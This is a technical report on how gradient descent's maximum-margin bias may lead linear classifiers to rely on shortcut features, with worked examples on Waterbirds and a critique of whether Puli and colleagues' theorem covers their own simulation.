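# Maximum-margin bias of gradient descent and shortcut features in linear classifiers

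## What shortcut features and margins are

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a trained classifier to rely on a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but may not elsewhere. If most training photographs of cows show grass and most photographs of camels show sand, a classifier can do well by using the background, but it will then fail on a cow in a desert. Shortcut learning occurs even in linear classifiers, which only compute a weighted sum of their inputs. Linear classifiers are useful for theory because one can often work out exactly which weights a training method produces.

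When a weighted sum of the features can separate the two classes without error, gradient descent, the standard training method, moves towards the separator with the largest margin, which is roughly the one whose boundary is farthest from the nearest training example. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argues that this bias towards large margins makes classifiers rely on shortcuts even when a better feature is available. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) replies that shortcuts can dominate even when training limits the margins. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) still describes the precise mechanism in neural networks as "not fully understood".

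### Birds on land and water

A stable feature has the same relation to the label in training and in use. A shortcut feature is correlated with the label in training, but that correlation may not hold in use. The usual test case is Waterbirds, an image task that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The label is "waterbird" for seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, and "landbird" for all other birds. The backgrounds show either water (ocean or lake) or land (forest). In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind appear against the matching background. The bird is the stable feature and the background is the shortcut.

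*Mind the GAP* (2024) gives the number of training images of each kind:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The 4,555 images on which background and label agree form the majority group, and the other 240 form the minority group. A rule that looks only at the background gets every majority image right and every minority image wrong, so it scores 95% on the training set. Average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether a classifier relies on a shortcut. Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy instead, which is the classifier's lowest accuracy across the four combinations of background and label.

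The two numbers can lie far apart. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, until it classified every training image correctly, its average test accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy 60.0%. (The average weights the four cells by their share of the training set. The test set itself puts half of each kind of bird against each background.)

Papers also call stable features "core" or "invariant" features, and shortcuts "spurious" features or "biased attributes". Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, note that the field has no unified formal definition of a shortcut. Some authors call a feature a shortcut when it fails under a change in the data, some when its link to the label is not causal, and some when small adversarial changes to the input can break it. This report uses the first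 definition because the debate about margins concerns changes in the data.

### Linear classifiers, losses and margins

A linear classifier multiplies each number in its input x = (x₁, …, x_d) by a weight and adds up the results, giving the output f(x) = w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. It predicts the label +1 if the output is positive and −1 if it is negative. The margin on an example with label y is m = y·f(x), which is positive when the prediction is correct.

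Doubling all the weights doubles every margin without changing any prediction, so the size of a margin is meaningful only relative to the norm of the weights, ‖w‖ (the square root of the sum of their squares). The maximum-margin classifier is therefore defined as the smallest-norm weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

Training means choosing weights that make a loss small, summed or averaged over the training examples. Three losses matter here, and each depends only on the margin:

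- the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), also called log-loss or, in its general form, cross-entropy;
- the exponential loss, e^(−m), which behaves almost identically once margins are large;
- the squared loss, ½(y − f(x))², which equals ½(1 − m)² because y is either 1 or −1.

The logistic and exponential losses keep falling as the margin grows, but more and more slowly. The squared loss is smallest at a margin of 1 and rises beyond it, so a margin of 3 gives the same loss as a margin of −1.

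Gradient descent lowers the total loss L in small steps. At each step it computes the gradient ∇L(w), which points in the direction in which L rises fastest, and moves the weights w the opposite way: w(t+1) = w(t) − η∇L(w(t)), where η is the step size.

A dataset is linearly separable if some weight vector gives every training example a positive margin. On such data, the logistic loss has no minimum at any finite set of weights, because scaling up a separating vector always lowers the loss. The weights therefore grow without limit under gradient descent, but Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the direction of the weights converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier. This bias is implicit because the loss has no term that favors this direction, and many other directions fit the labels equally well.

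Each Waterbirds image can be reduced to two numbers, one for the bird and one for the background. The bird's number is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The background's number is +2 for water and −2 for land, which is larger in size to represent a feature that takes up more of the picture. Every image is then one of four points. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) uses this dataset as its simplest case. A gull over a forest has the label +1 and the input (1, −2). With a weight of 1 on the bird and 0.25 on the background, its margin is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

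Here are three possible classifiers, with the average logistic loss when 95% of the images belong to the majority group:

| Weights (bird, background) | Majority margin | Minority margin | Average loss | Average loss, weights × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.00005 |
| (1, 0.25) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.215 | 0.0003 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.240 | 0.25 |

At the original scale, (0.5, 0.5), which gets the whole minority group wrong, has a lower loss than (1, 0), which ignores the background and makes no mistakes. When the weights are multiplied by ten, the loss of (0.5, 0.5) barely changes, because its negative margins grow in size along with its positive ones. The lowest loss is now that of (1, 0), whose smallest margin is the largest of the three. It is also the maximum-margin classifier for these four points.

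### Noisy and perfect stable features

A classifier sometimes relies on a shortcut simply because the shortcut carries information that the stable feature lacks. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) simulated such a case in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. Each example has 100 stable coordinates, each equal to the label plus noise of variance 100, and 100 shortcut coordinates, each equal to a second attribute plus noise of variance 1. The attribute matches the label in 90% of examples.

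Averaging the stable coordinates gives the label plus noise of variance 1, which is enough to classify 84% of the examples correctly. Averaging the shortcut coordinates gives the attribute almost perfectly, and predicting the label from the attribute alone is 90% accurate. The best possible predictor combines both averages and is about 93% accurate, with 98% accuracy in the majority group but only 46% in the minority group. So even the optimal predictor for the training distribution does worse than random guessing where the shortcut misleads, without any bias from the training algorithm.

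For this reason, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, compare a model's reliance on a shortcut with that of the statistically optimal classifier and count only the excess as bias.

When the stable feature is perfect, meaning that it determines the label without error, the background adds nothing once the bird is known. The best predictor on the training distribution then uses the stable feature alone, and it remains the best however the backgrounds change. Nagarajan and colleagues and Puli and colleagues both place Waterbirds in this category, and both ask why training produces a classifier that also uses the background when one could reach zero loss using the bird alone.

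The perfect stable feature is an idealisation, though probably a mild one. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports results on a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels, which implies that some of the original labels are wrong. Puli and colleagues found similar errors in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits labelled by hair colour, where some blond people are labelled "not blond".

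When training data is finite, relying a little on a shortcut can reduce error on new data from the same distribution, even if the label doesn't depend on the shortcut. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, studied linear regression with the squared loss, where the label depends only on the stable feature and random noise. With more examples than weights and no penalty on large weights, on average the fitted model does not rely on the shortcut. But the penalty that gives the lowest test error lies in a range where reliance is positive and increases with the penalty.

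### Three meanings of "relies on the shortcut"

If a linear classifier's inputs are a stable feature, a shortcut and irrelevant noise coordinates, its margin on a majority example is a + c + n, where a, c and n are the contributions of the stable feature, the shortcut and the noise. On a minority example the shortcut points the other way, so the margin is a − c + n. Flipping the shortcut therefore reduces a majority example's margin by 2c.

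"The classifier relies on the shortcut" can mean that c, the weight on the shortcut, is not zero. This is the weakest version of the claim, and it may have no practical consequences. Puli and colleagues give an example with 1,000 training examples and 200 input coordinates in which the trained classifier has a nonzero weight on the shortcut and still classifies every test example correctly.

It can also mean that c is larger than a, in which case the shortcut dominates. Puli and colleagues' main theorem is about dominance, as is the reply by Lim and colleagues, who compare the weights a fitted model places on different features. When the shortcut dominates, a − c is negative. The noise in a new minority example is as likely to help as to hurt, so the classifier is right on such examples at most half the time. It can still be right on every training example, because training can fit the noise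 weights to those particular examples.

Finally, the phrase can mean that the classifier makes errors when the shortcut flips, which is close to what worst-group accuracy measures. These errors can occur even when the shortcut does not dominate. Suppose a = 1, c = 0.5, and the noise contribution is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.5. The stable feature counts for twice as much as the shortcut, but accuracy is 99.9% in the majority group and 84% in the minority group. In real image data, groups may also differ in difficulty or label quality, so a low worst-group accuracy is only indirect evidence about c.

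Much of the disagreement about margins depends on distinguishing whether a classifier gives a shortcut any weight, whether the shortcut dominates, and how accurate the classifier is on its worst group. An account of why shortcuts dominate can still be correct if a loss that limits margins leaves some weight on the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy can also improve without that weight falling to zero.

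### The question about margins

The preference for large margins could be necessary for shortcut dominance, sufficient for it, or one cause among several. If it is necessary, dominance should disappear whenever training no longer favours large margins. It can be sufficient only under certain conditions on the data, since the maximum-margin classifier in the four-point example gives the background no weight. If it is one of several causes, removing it should reduce shortcut dominance in some datasets and do little in others.

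There are four accounts of what drives the reliance when the stable feature is perfect or nearly so:

- On the margin account of Puli and colleagues, a classifier can reach the required margins with smaller weights by using a large-scale shortcut for the majority group and noise for the minority group than by depending mainly on the stable feature.
- Nagarajan and colleagues locate one cause in the geometry of the data: the maximum-margin classifier uses the shortcut when the minority group needs much smaller weights to classify by stable features than the whole dataset does.
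- The same authors find another cause in the course of training, since gradient descent picks up the shortcut in its early steps when the groups are unequal in size and then sheds it extremely slowly.
- Lim and colleagues hold that fitting the labels is enough, because even under the squared loss the best linear fit gives more weight to features of the larger clusters of examples, provided the examples within each cluster vary.

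The margin and geometry accounts both describe the maximum-margin classifier, but they attribute its use of the shortcut to different properties of the data. The training account concerns gradient descent that stops well before it reaches that classifier. Only the label-fitting account applies to a loss that penalises large margins from the start.

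## Why gradient descent on separable data approaches the maximum-margin classifier

The margin account and the geometry account both assume that training leads towards the maximum-margin classifier. That assumption rests on a theorem by Soudry and colleagues, which describes the limit as training continues indefinitely. Its proof shows which examples determine that limit.

### The theorem and its conditions

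To simplify the notation, we multiply each training input xᵢ by its label yᵢ to get zᵢ = yᵢxᵢ. The margin of example i is then w·zᵢ, and w separates the data if every margin is positive. In the four-point version of Waterbirds, every majority image becomes z = (1, 2) and every minority image becomes z = (1, −2), whichever bird it shows.

The theorem has three conditions:

- The training data is linearly separable.
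- The loss is smooth and falls towards zero as the margin m grows, and its slope shrinks like e^(−m) when m is large. The logistic loss qualifies, because its slope is −1/(1 + e^m).
- The step size η is below 2/(βσ²). Here β is the fastest rate at which the slope of the loss can change (¼ for the logistic loss), and σ is the largest singular value of the data matrix, which is large when the inputs are long and point in similar directions.

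The last condition is not very restrictive. For the average logistic loss on the four-point dataset, it allows any step size below about 1.65.

Under these conditions, the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the maximum-margin classifier and ρ(t) is a residual. For almost every dataset the residual stays bounded, and in the exceptional cases it grows no faster than log log t. The first term therefore outgrows the second, and the direction w(t)/‖w(t)‖ converges to ŵ/‖ŵ‖. The starting weights affect only the residual.

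The theorem's step-size condition is not always needed for the logistic loss. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, Wu, Braverman and Lee (2023) proved that, under a mild extra assumption about the data, any constant step size leads to the same direction, even one so large that the loss goes up and down. But with the exponential loss, they found that large steps can make gradient descent diverge.

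Convergence to the maximum-margin classifier depends on the data being separable. *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2018) showed that if some examples cannot be separated, the weights settle at finite values in the directions those examples span and grow only along a ray defined by the rest of the data.

### Why the weights grow without limit

On separable data the gradient is never zero. The gradient of the summed loss is ∇L(w) = Σ ℓ′(w·zᵢ) zᵢ, where ℓ′ is the slope of the loss. Take any separating vector w\* and multiply:

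w\*·∇L(w) = Σ ℓ′(w·zᵢ)(w\*·zᵢ).

Every slope is negative and every w\*·zᵢ is positive, so this sum is negative for any finite w. A zero gradient would make the sum zero, so the loss has no minimum at any finite w.

Gradient descent nevertheless drives the gradient to zero. With a small enough step size, each step lowers the loss by at least a fixed multiple of ‖∇L‖². The loss starts at a finite value and cannot fall below zero, so the sum of these reductions is finite and ‖∇L‖ must go to zero. The terms in the sum above all have the same sign and cannot cancel, so the slope must go to zero on each example. That happens only if every margin goes to infinity. The loss then goes to zero and the norm of the weights goes to infinity.

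This is true of any smooth loss that keeps falling towards zero, but the exponential tail determines the direction in which the weights grow.

### Why the smallest margins come to dominate

With the exponential loss, a gradient step adds η Σ e^(−w·zᵢ) zᵢ to the weights. Each example contributes zᵢ multiplied by a coefficient that decays exponentially with the example's margin, w·zᵢ. When the weights are small, the coefficients are similar, so large groups of examples dominate the sum. As the weights grow, small differences in margin outweigh large differences in group size.

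The four-point dataset shows how quickly this happens. Take the weights (1, 0.25), which classify every image correctly but give the background some weight, and scale them up:

| Weights (bird, background) | Majority margin | Minority margin | Minority share of the coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.25) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 12.5% |
| (5, 1.25) | 7.5 | 2.5 | 89% |
| (10, 2.5) | 15 | 5 | 99.9% |

The minority makes up only 5% of the images in every row, but at the largest scale it supplies almost the whole gradient. Its vector is (1, −2), so a gradient step at that scale raises the bird's weight and lowers the background's. The direction (1, 0.25) therefore cannot be the limit.

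For the general case, suppose the direction of the weights settles on a unit vector u, so that w is roughly g·u for a growing number g. If one example has the smallest margin along u and a second has a margin larger by d, the ratio of the second example's coefficient to the first's is e^(−gd). This ratio goes to zero as g grows, so in the end only the examples with the smallest margin contribute.

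The weights are the starting point plus the sum of all the steps. As the norm of the weights grows, the starting point and the early steps become negligible, so the limiting direction must be a sum of the smallest-margin examples with nonnegative coefficients.

A loss with a heavier tail would not have this effect. If its slope shrank like a power of the margin, doubling all the margins would leave the ratio between two examples' coefficients unchanged, so examples with large margins would keep their influence.

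### The hard-margin problem and its dual

The maximum-margin classifier is the solution of the hard-margin problem:

minimise ½‖w‖² subject to w·zᵢ ≥ 1 for every i.

The margin is "hard" because no example may fall short of it. The hard-margin classifier is the original form of the support vector machine, a standard method for linear classification.

To solve the problem, introduce a multiplier αᵢ ≥ 0 for each constraint and form the Lagrangian ½‖w‖² − Σ αᵢ(w·zᵢ − 1). Setting its derivative with respect to w to zero gives w = Σ αᵢzᵢ. Substituting this back gives the dual problem, which has one variable per example instead of one per feature:

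maximise Σ αᵢ − ½‖Σ αᵢzᵢ‖² subject to αᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

The solutions of the two problems satisfy the following optimality conditions (the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker, or KKT, conditions):

- ŵ = Σ αᵢzᵢ, with every αᵢ ≥ 0;
- ŵ·zᵢ ≥ 1 for every i;
- αᵢ = 0 whenever ŵ·zᵢ > 1.

The examples with a margin of exactly 1 are the support vectors. All the others have αᵢ = 0, and deleting them from the training set would not change ŵ.

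The limiting direction of gradient descent meets these conditions once we rescale it so that its smallest margin is 1. It is a non-negative combination of the examples with the smallest margin, and all other examples have larger margins.

The conditions ensure that no vector satisfying the constraints is shorter than ŵ. Every example with a positive αᵢ has ŵ·zᵢ = 1, so ‖ŵ‖² = Σ αᵢ(zᵢ·ŵ) = Σ αᵢ. Any other w that satisfies the constraints has ŵ·w = Σ αᵢ(zᵢ·w) ≥ Σ αᵢ = ‖ŵ‖², so it cannot be shorter than ŵ.

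The best achievable minimum margin among weight vectors of norm 1 is γ = 1/‖ŵ‖, so a shorter ŵ means a wider gap between the classes.

In the four-point dataset, ŵ = (1, 0) and every image is a support vector. The multipliers sum to ½ for the majority and ½ for the minority, since ½(1, 2) + ½(1, −2) = (1, 0). Duplicating an image only repeats an existing constraint, so ŵ is the same whether the minority is 5% or 50% of the data. Group sizes can affect the classifier only through the residual ρ(t).

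Gradient descent also solves the dual problem. Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Characterizing the implicit bias via a primal-dual analysis*, rescaled the coefficients e^(−w·zᵢ) to sum to 1 and tracked the resulting example weights qᵢ through training. The more a gradient step raises an example's margin, the smaller the factor that multiplies its qᵢ. The weights are then rescaled to sum to 1.

This is mirror descent on ½‖Σ qᵢzᵢ‖². With suitable step sizes, this quantity never increases, and the rescaled multipliers αᵢ attain its minimum, γ²/2. The effective size of each mirror-descent step is η times the current loss, so progress towards the maximum margin slows as the loss falls.

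### From a plausible limit to a proof

The argument about coefficients relied on the assumption that the direction of the weights has a limit. Soudry and colleagues also prove this, and the proof is short for the exponential loss with infinitely small steps. Here t is continuous time.

We compare the weights with the explicit path ŵ log t + w̃, where the fixed vector w̃ satisfies e^(−w̃·zᵢ) = αᵢ on every support vector. Along this path, each support vector has margin log t + w̃·zᵢ, so its coefficient is αᵢ/t. Together the support vectors contribute Σ αᵢzᵢ/t = ŵ/t, which is the path's velocity, so the path would be an exact solution if there were no other examples.

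Let r(t) be the difference between the actual weights and this path. Two things could make r grow:

- The first is the support vectors. If a support vector's margin is larger than on the path, its coefficient is below αᵢ/t, and its margin grows more slowly than it would on the path. If the margin is smaller, the opposite happens. Either way, the contribution of the support vectors never increases ‖r‖.
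- The other examples do disturb the path. But their margins under ŵ are at least some number θ greater than 1, so their effect on ‖r‖² shrinks like t^(−θ). Added up over all time, this is finite.

So r stays bounded, and the weights grow like ŵ log t. The full proof has the same structure, but also handles finite steps and losses that are only approximately exponential.

No suitable w̃ exists if the optimal αᵢ of some support vector is zero. These are the cases in which the residual can grow like log log t, and they occur with probability zero when the data is drawn from a continuous distribution.

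### How fast each quantity changes

The theorem gives rates for several quantities at once:

| Quantity | Order of magnitude after t steps |
|---|---|
| Training loss | 1/t |
| Norm of the weights | log t |
| Distance between the weights' direction and that of ŵ | 1/log t |
| Shortfall of the smallest margin, per unit of weight norm, from γ | 1/log t |

(In the exceptional datasets, the bound on the distance is log log t / log t.)

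The first two rates have a simple explanation, which Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, sets out for the average exponential loss and inputs of length at most 1. The length of the gradient then lies between γL and L. With infinitely small steps, the loss falls at the rate ‖∇L‖², so this rate lies between γ²L² and L². If L₀ is the loss at the start, integrating gives

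1/(1/L₀ + t) ≤ L ≤ 1/(1/L₀ + γ²t).

When the inputs have length at most 1, no margin can exceed the norm of the weights, so a loss of L requires a norm of at least log(1/L). The norm therefore grows at least as fast as log t.

The direction of the weight vector converges much more slowly than the loss. Soudry and colleagues show that their convergence rate for the direction cannot be improved in general, using a dataset with a single example, z = (1, 0). The gradient never changes the second weight. If training starts from the weights (0, 1), the first weight is log(1 + t), where t is roughly the number of steps times the step size. At t = 22,000, the weights are (10, 1) and the loss is about 0.00005. The second weight's size relative to the first halves when the first reaches 20, at t = 485 million.

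The number of steps needed generally grows exponentially with 1/ε, where ε is the acceptable error in the direction (Vardi, 2022, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*). For the exponential loss and a constant step size, Ji and Telgarsky prove a rate of log n / log t, where n is the number of examples and t is the number of steps, and show that it is tight in both n and t.

### Training after every example is fitted

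Training error depends only on the signs of the margins, while the loss also depends on their sizes. Once all the signs are right, the training error is zero but the gradient is not, so gradient descent keeps changing both the norm and the direction of the weights. Only the change in direction affects predictions, and it can change them on new examples even while every training example stays correctly classified.

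Soudry and colleagues offer this as a reason why it can pay to continue training after the training error reaches zero. They illustrate it with a convolutional network that they trained for 4,000 epochs (passes through the training data) on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes:

| Epoch | Norm of last layer | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
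| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.54 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The norm grows slowly while the training loss falls sharply, as the theorem would predict. The evidence that accuracy keeps improving once the network makes no training errors is weaker, because nearly all of the improvement came before that point and the last 2,000 epochs reduced the validation error by only 0.02 percentage points. The results also come from a single run of a nonlinear network, to which the theorem does not directly apply.

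In the linear case, validation loss rises because of the examples that ŵ misclassifies. Each has a negative margin whose size grows like log t, so its logistic loss also grows like log t, even if the number of errors is falling. If a classifier relies on a shortcut, its loss on misclassified minority examples can therefore keep rising without the classifier becoming more dependent on the shortcut.

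### The contrast with squared loss

The squared loss rises when an example's margin exceeds 1, so the gradient for that example pushes its margin back toward 1. The loss therefore has a minimum at finite weights, and gradient descent with a suitable step size converges to it.

If the classifier has enough weights to give every example a margin of exactly 1, there may be many such minima. Vardi notes that gradient descent reaches the one closest to the starting weights. Starting from zero, it solves this problem:

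minimise ½‖w‖² subject to w·zᵢ = 1 for every i.

The only difference from the hard-margin problem is the equality sign, but the solutions can be quite different. For two examples, z = (1, 0) and z = (2, 1), the maximum-margin classifier is (1, 0). It gives them margins of 1 and 2, so the second example is not a support vector and does not affect the solution. The squared loss leads to (1, −1), where the negative weight serves only to reduce the second margin from 2 to 1.

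The two solutions agree when every example is a support vector, as in the four-point dataset, where both are (1, 0). *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes both solutions as cases of implicit bias. Training selects a specific weight vector under the squared loss but only a direction under the logistic loss.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not distinguish stable features from shortcuts, because the hard-margin problem treats all input coordinates alike. The weight each one receives depends on the data. If the four-point dataset had no minority images, the only constraint would be a margin of at least 1 at z = (1, 2). The solution would be ŵ = (0.2, 0.4), with the bird contributing 0.2 to the margin and the background 0.8. A single minority image changes the solution to (1, 0), and adding copies of that image does not change it further.

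Real inputs also contain noise coordinates. According to the maximum-margin explanation, the classifier uses these to fit the minority images. Whether the smallest-norm solution does this depends on factors such as the scale of the features and the number of coordinates.

Vardi explains the maximum-margin classifier's good test performance with standard bounds under which a large margin implies low error on new data. These bounds assume that the new data come from the training distribution, so they don't guarantee low error when the classifier is used on data with different backgrounds.

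The other open question is how close a real training run gets to the limit. The error in the direction is roughly the size of the residual divided by ‖ŵ‖ log t. Log t is 13.8 after a million steps and 20.7 after a billion, so if the residual has settled, training a thousand times longer reduces the error by only a third. Bao proves that rough alignment with ŵ can come much earlier, but a roughly aligned classifier may still give a shortcut more weight than ŵ does.

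## The case that maximising the margin causes shortcut reliance

On the four-point dataset, the maximum-margin classifier puts no weight on the background. Puli and colleagues argue that this changes once the inputs also contain noise, as real inputs do. A classifier can then use the shortcut for the majority group and use the noise to memorise the minority group. This can require much smaller weights than using the stable feature would, so the maximum-margin bias of gradient descent favours the shortcut.

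### The data and the training run

Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a shortcut z, which equals y with probability ρ and −y otherwise. The input has d coordinates:

x = (B·z, y, δ).

Here B is a number greater than 1, and δ consists of d − 2 independent standard normal noise values. The second coordinate is the label, so the stable feature predicts the label perfectly and the data is always linearly separable. The factor B makes the shortcut more prominent than the stable feature and enlarges the gradient for the shortcut's weight. Puli and colleagues wanted this larger gradient because other researchers had found that classifiers usually learn shortcuts first.

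They trained a linear classifier with the logistic loss on 1,000 examples, with ρ = 0.9, B = 10 and d = 300. They tested it on 1,000 new examples with ρ = 0.1, where the shortcut disagreed with the label about 90% of the time. After 50,000 epochs the classifier got every training example right, but its test accuracy was below 40%. It was right on about 90% of new majority examples and about 30% of new minority examples. The training loss was around 10⁻⁹, so training had not got stuck at a poor solution. The classifier also had fewer weights than training examples, which usually makes overfitting less of a concern.

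We can roughly estimate how much the classifier relied on each feature from the two group accuracies. Let a and c again be the contributions of the stable feature and the shortcut to the margin, and let s be the standard deviation of the noise contribution on new examples. An accuracy of 90% on the majority means that a + c is about 1.28s, and 30% on the minority means that a − c is about −0.52s. So a is about 0.38s and c is about 0.90s, which means the shortcut contributed about 2.4 times as much to the margin as the stable feature.

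### Why the shortcut can cost less norm

A simplified calculation shows why preferring small weights can favour this arrangement. Suppose the shortcut contributes m to the margin of a majority example and the stable feature contributes 1 − m, for a total margin of 1. On a minority example the shortcut counts against the label, so the margin is (1 − m) − m = 1 − 2m. The noise weights have to contribute the remaining 2m to bring that margin up to 1.

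Each contribution has a price in squared norm:

- The stable coordinate has size 1, so its weight is 1 − m and costs (1 − m)².
- The shortcut coordinate has size B, so its weight is only m/B and costs m²/B².
- For the noise, add up the k minority examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label, and scale the sum by 2m/d. A noise vector has a squared length of about d, so each minority example gets about 2m from its own term. If the vectors are orthogonal, the cost is (2m/d)² · k · d = 4m²k/d.

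The maximum-margin classifier minimises the total,

(1 − m)² + m²/B² + 4m²k/d.

Setting the derivative to zero gives

m = 1 / (1 + 1/B² + 4k/d).

With 10 minority examples, d = 300 and B = 10, m is about 0.87:

| Shortcut's contribution m | Cost of stable feature | Cost of shortcut | Cost of noise | Total squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.003 | 0.033 | 0.286 |
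| 0.87 | 0.017 | 0.008 | 0.101 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.133 | 0.143 |

The best mixture has an eighth of the squared norm of the classifier that uses only the stable feature, so its margin per unit of norm is almost three times as large. It would classify only about 1% of new minority examples correctly, because their noise is unrelated to the noise it memorised and their margins therefore centre on 1 − 2m = −0.75.

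In this calculation, the shortcut dominates when 1/B² + 4k/d is below 1. This requires the shortcut to have a larger scale than the stable feature, and more than four dimensions for each minority example. The condition does not depend on the number of majority examples because the calculation ignores random overlaps between noise vectors. With these overlaps, weights that fit the minority's noise also shift every majority example's margin by a random amount, with a standard deviation of about 2m√(k/d). This is 0.32 in the example above, so some majority examples would have margins below 1 and the classifier would have to compensate.

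### Why the argument needs noise

We can make the calculation exact without assuming anything about overlaps. Let V be the smallest squared norm that gives every training example a margin of at least 1 without any use of the stable feature. If the stable feature contributes a, the other coordinates have to supply at least 1 − a on every example, and the cheapest way to do this costs (1 − a)²V. Minimising a² + (1 − a)²V gives

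a = V / (1 + V).

The simplified formula is the special case V = 1/B² + 4k/d. If the shortcut and the noise together cannot separate the training set, no finite V exists, so a = 1 and the maximum-margin classifier uses only the stable feature, however large B is. So when a perfect stable feature is present, the classifier uses other coordinates only if they can separate the training set by themselves.

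Without noise coordinates, the maximum-margin classifier never relies on the shortcut, provided that each group has at least one example. Any weight on the shortcut that favours the correct label for the majority counts against it for the minority. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two features, both 0 or 1, in which the stable feature determines the label. Any classifier whose stable weight exceeds the size of its shortcut weight makes no training errors, but the maximum-margin classifier puts no weight on the shortcut.

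Puli and colleagues say this work by Ahuja and colleagues concludes that standard training learns only the stable feature, and they attribute that conclusion to the missing noise. They are right about the role of noise but not quite fair about the conclusion, because Ahuja and colleagues say in a footnote that the maximum-margin classifier solves the problem in this example but not in general.

### Theorem 1 and Corollary 1

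Puli and colleagues prove a version of the argument that does account for overlaps. Their Theorem 1 concerns the maximum-margin classifier on n training examples from the model above, k of them in the minority group. It states that there are positive constants C₁, C₂ and N₀ such that the shortcut contributes more than the stable feature (c > a), with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n) over the draw of the training set, whenever

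- n > N₀,
- 0 < k < n/10,
- d ≥ C₁ k log(3n), and
- B > C₂ √(d/k).

In words, the minority must be small, with many noise coordinates per minority example, and the shortcut's scale must be large enough relative to the number of noise coordinates. Since c > a, the classifier is right on new minority examples at most half the time.

Corollary 1 extends this to classifiers with fewer weights than training examples. If d = τn for some τ between 0 and 1, the shortcut still dominates when

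k < n · min(1/10, τ/(C₁ log(3n))),

as long as B meets the same condition as before. Puli and colleagues put a lot of weight on this case. Other researchers, including Nagarajan and colleagues, had studied classifiers with more weights than examples, which leaves open the possibility that the excess weights are to blame.

### How the proof works

The proof takes the classifiers that give every training example a margin of at least 1 and splits them into those with c > a and those with a ≥ c. If the shortest weight vector in the first group is shorter than every weight vector in the second, the maximum-margin classifier must be in the first group.

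For the first group, finding one short vector is enough. Puli and colleagues construct it much as in the simplified calculation, but put no weight on the stable feature. The shortcut contributes slightly more than 1. The noise weights are again the sum of the minority's noise vectors, now scaled by about 2/d, so for each minority example the noise adds about 2 and the shortcut subtracts about 1.

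This construction works because the noise weights affect minority margins much more than majority margins. Before scaling, a minority example's own noise vector adds about d to its margin. A majority example's margin changes only through the inner products of its noise with the minority noise vectors in the sum, which average zero and are each typically about √d in size. With enough dimensions, the first effect is much larger than the second, so a small increase in the shortcut's contribution offsets even the largest loss of margin among majority examples. The squared norm of the whole weight vector is about 4k/d + 1/B².

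For the second group, the proof needs a lower bound that holds for every classifier with a ≥ c, including those that also use noise. Here it uses the dual problem, in which any set of non-negative multipliers gives a lower bound on the squared norm. Puli and colleagues give equal multipliers to all k minority examples and to 9k majority examples, which is where the condition k < n/10 comes from. They choose one more multiplier, for the constraint a ≥ c, so that the terms with B cancel. The resulting bound is about

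1 / (4 + d/(10k)),

which approaches 10k/d when d is much larger than k. A classifier that depends mainly on the stable feature therefore needs a squared norm of at least about 10k/d, while one that depends on the shortcut can manage with about 4k/d if B is large.

The gap in the final inequality is smaller than the gap between these two figures. The condition on B allows the shortcut's term to be as much as half of the noise's term, which raises the upper bound to 6k/d. The proof also reduces the lower bound by a third to simplify it, leaving about 6.7k/d. Random fluctuations in the noise must be smaller than the remaining gap, so the constant C₁ has to be very large.

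### Whether the theorem covers the run

The constants, worked out from the paper's appendix, are C₁ ≈ 5.6 million and C₂ ≈ 0.69. C₁ is proportional to 1/C², where C ≈ 0.009 is the relative size of the fluctuations the proof allows.

In the 1,000-example run, k is about 100 and log(3n) is about 8. For the theorem to apply, d would have to be at least 4.5 billion, but the run has d = 300. Even with a single minority example, d would have to be about 45 million. Such a large d/k also makes the condition on B stricter, so that B must be above roughly 4,600 when n = 1,000. One step of the proof uses d/k > 80, but d/k is about 3 in the run.

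The run may also violate the condition k < n/10. With ρ = 0.9, the expected minority size is exactly n/10, so the condition fails in about half of all draws. The appendix shows that the condition holds with high probability when ρ is at least 0.9 + √(log(3n)/n), which is 0.99 for n = 1,000.

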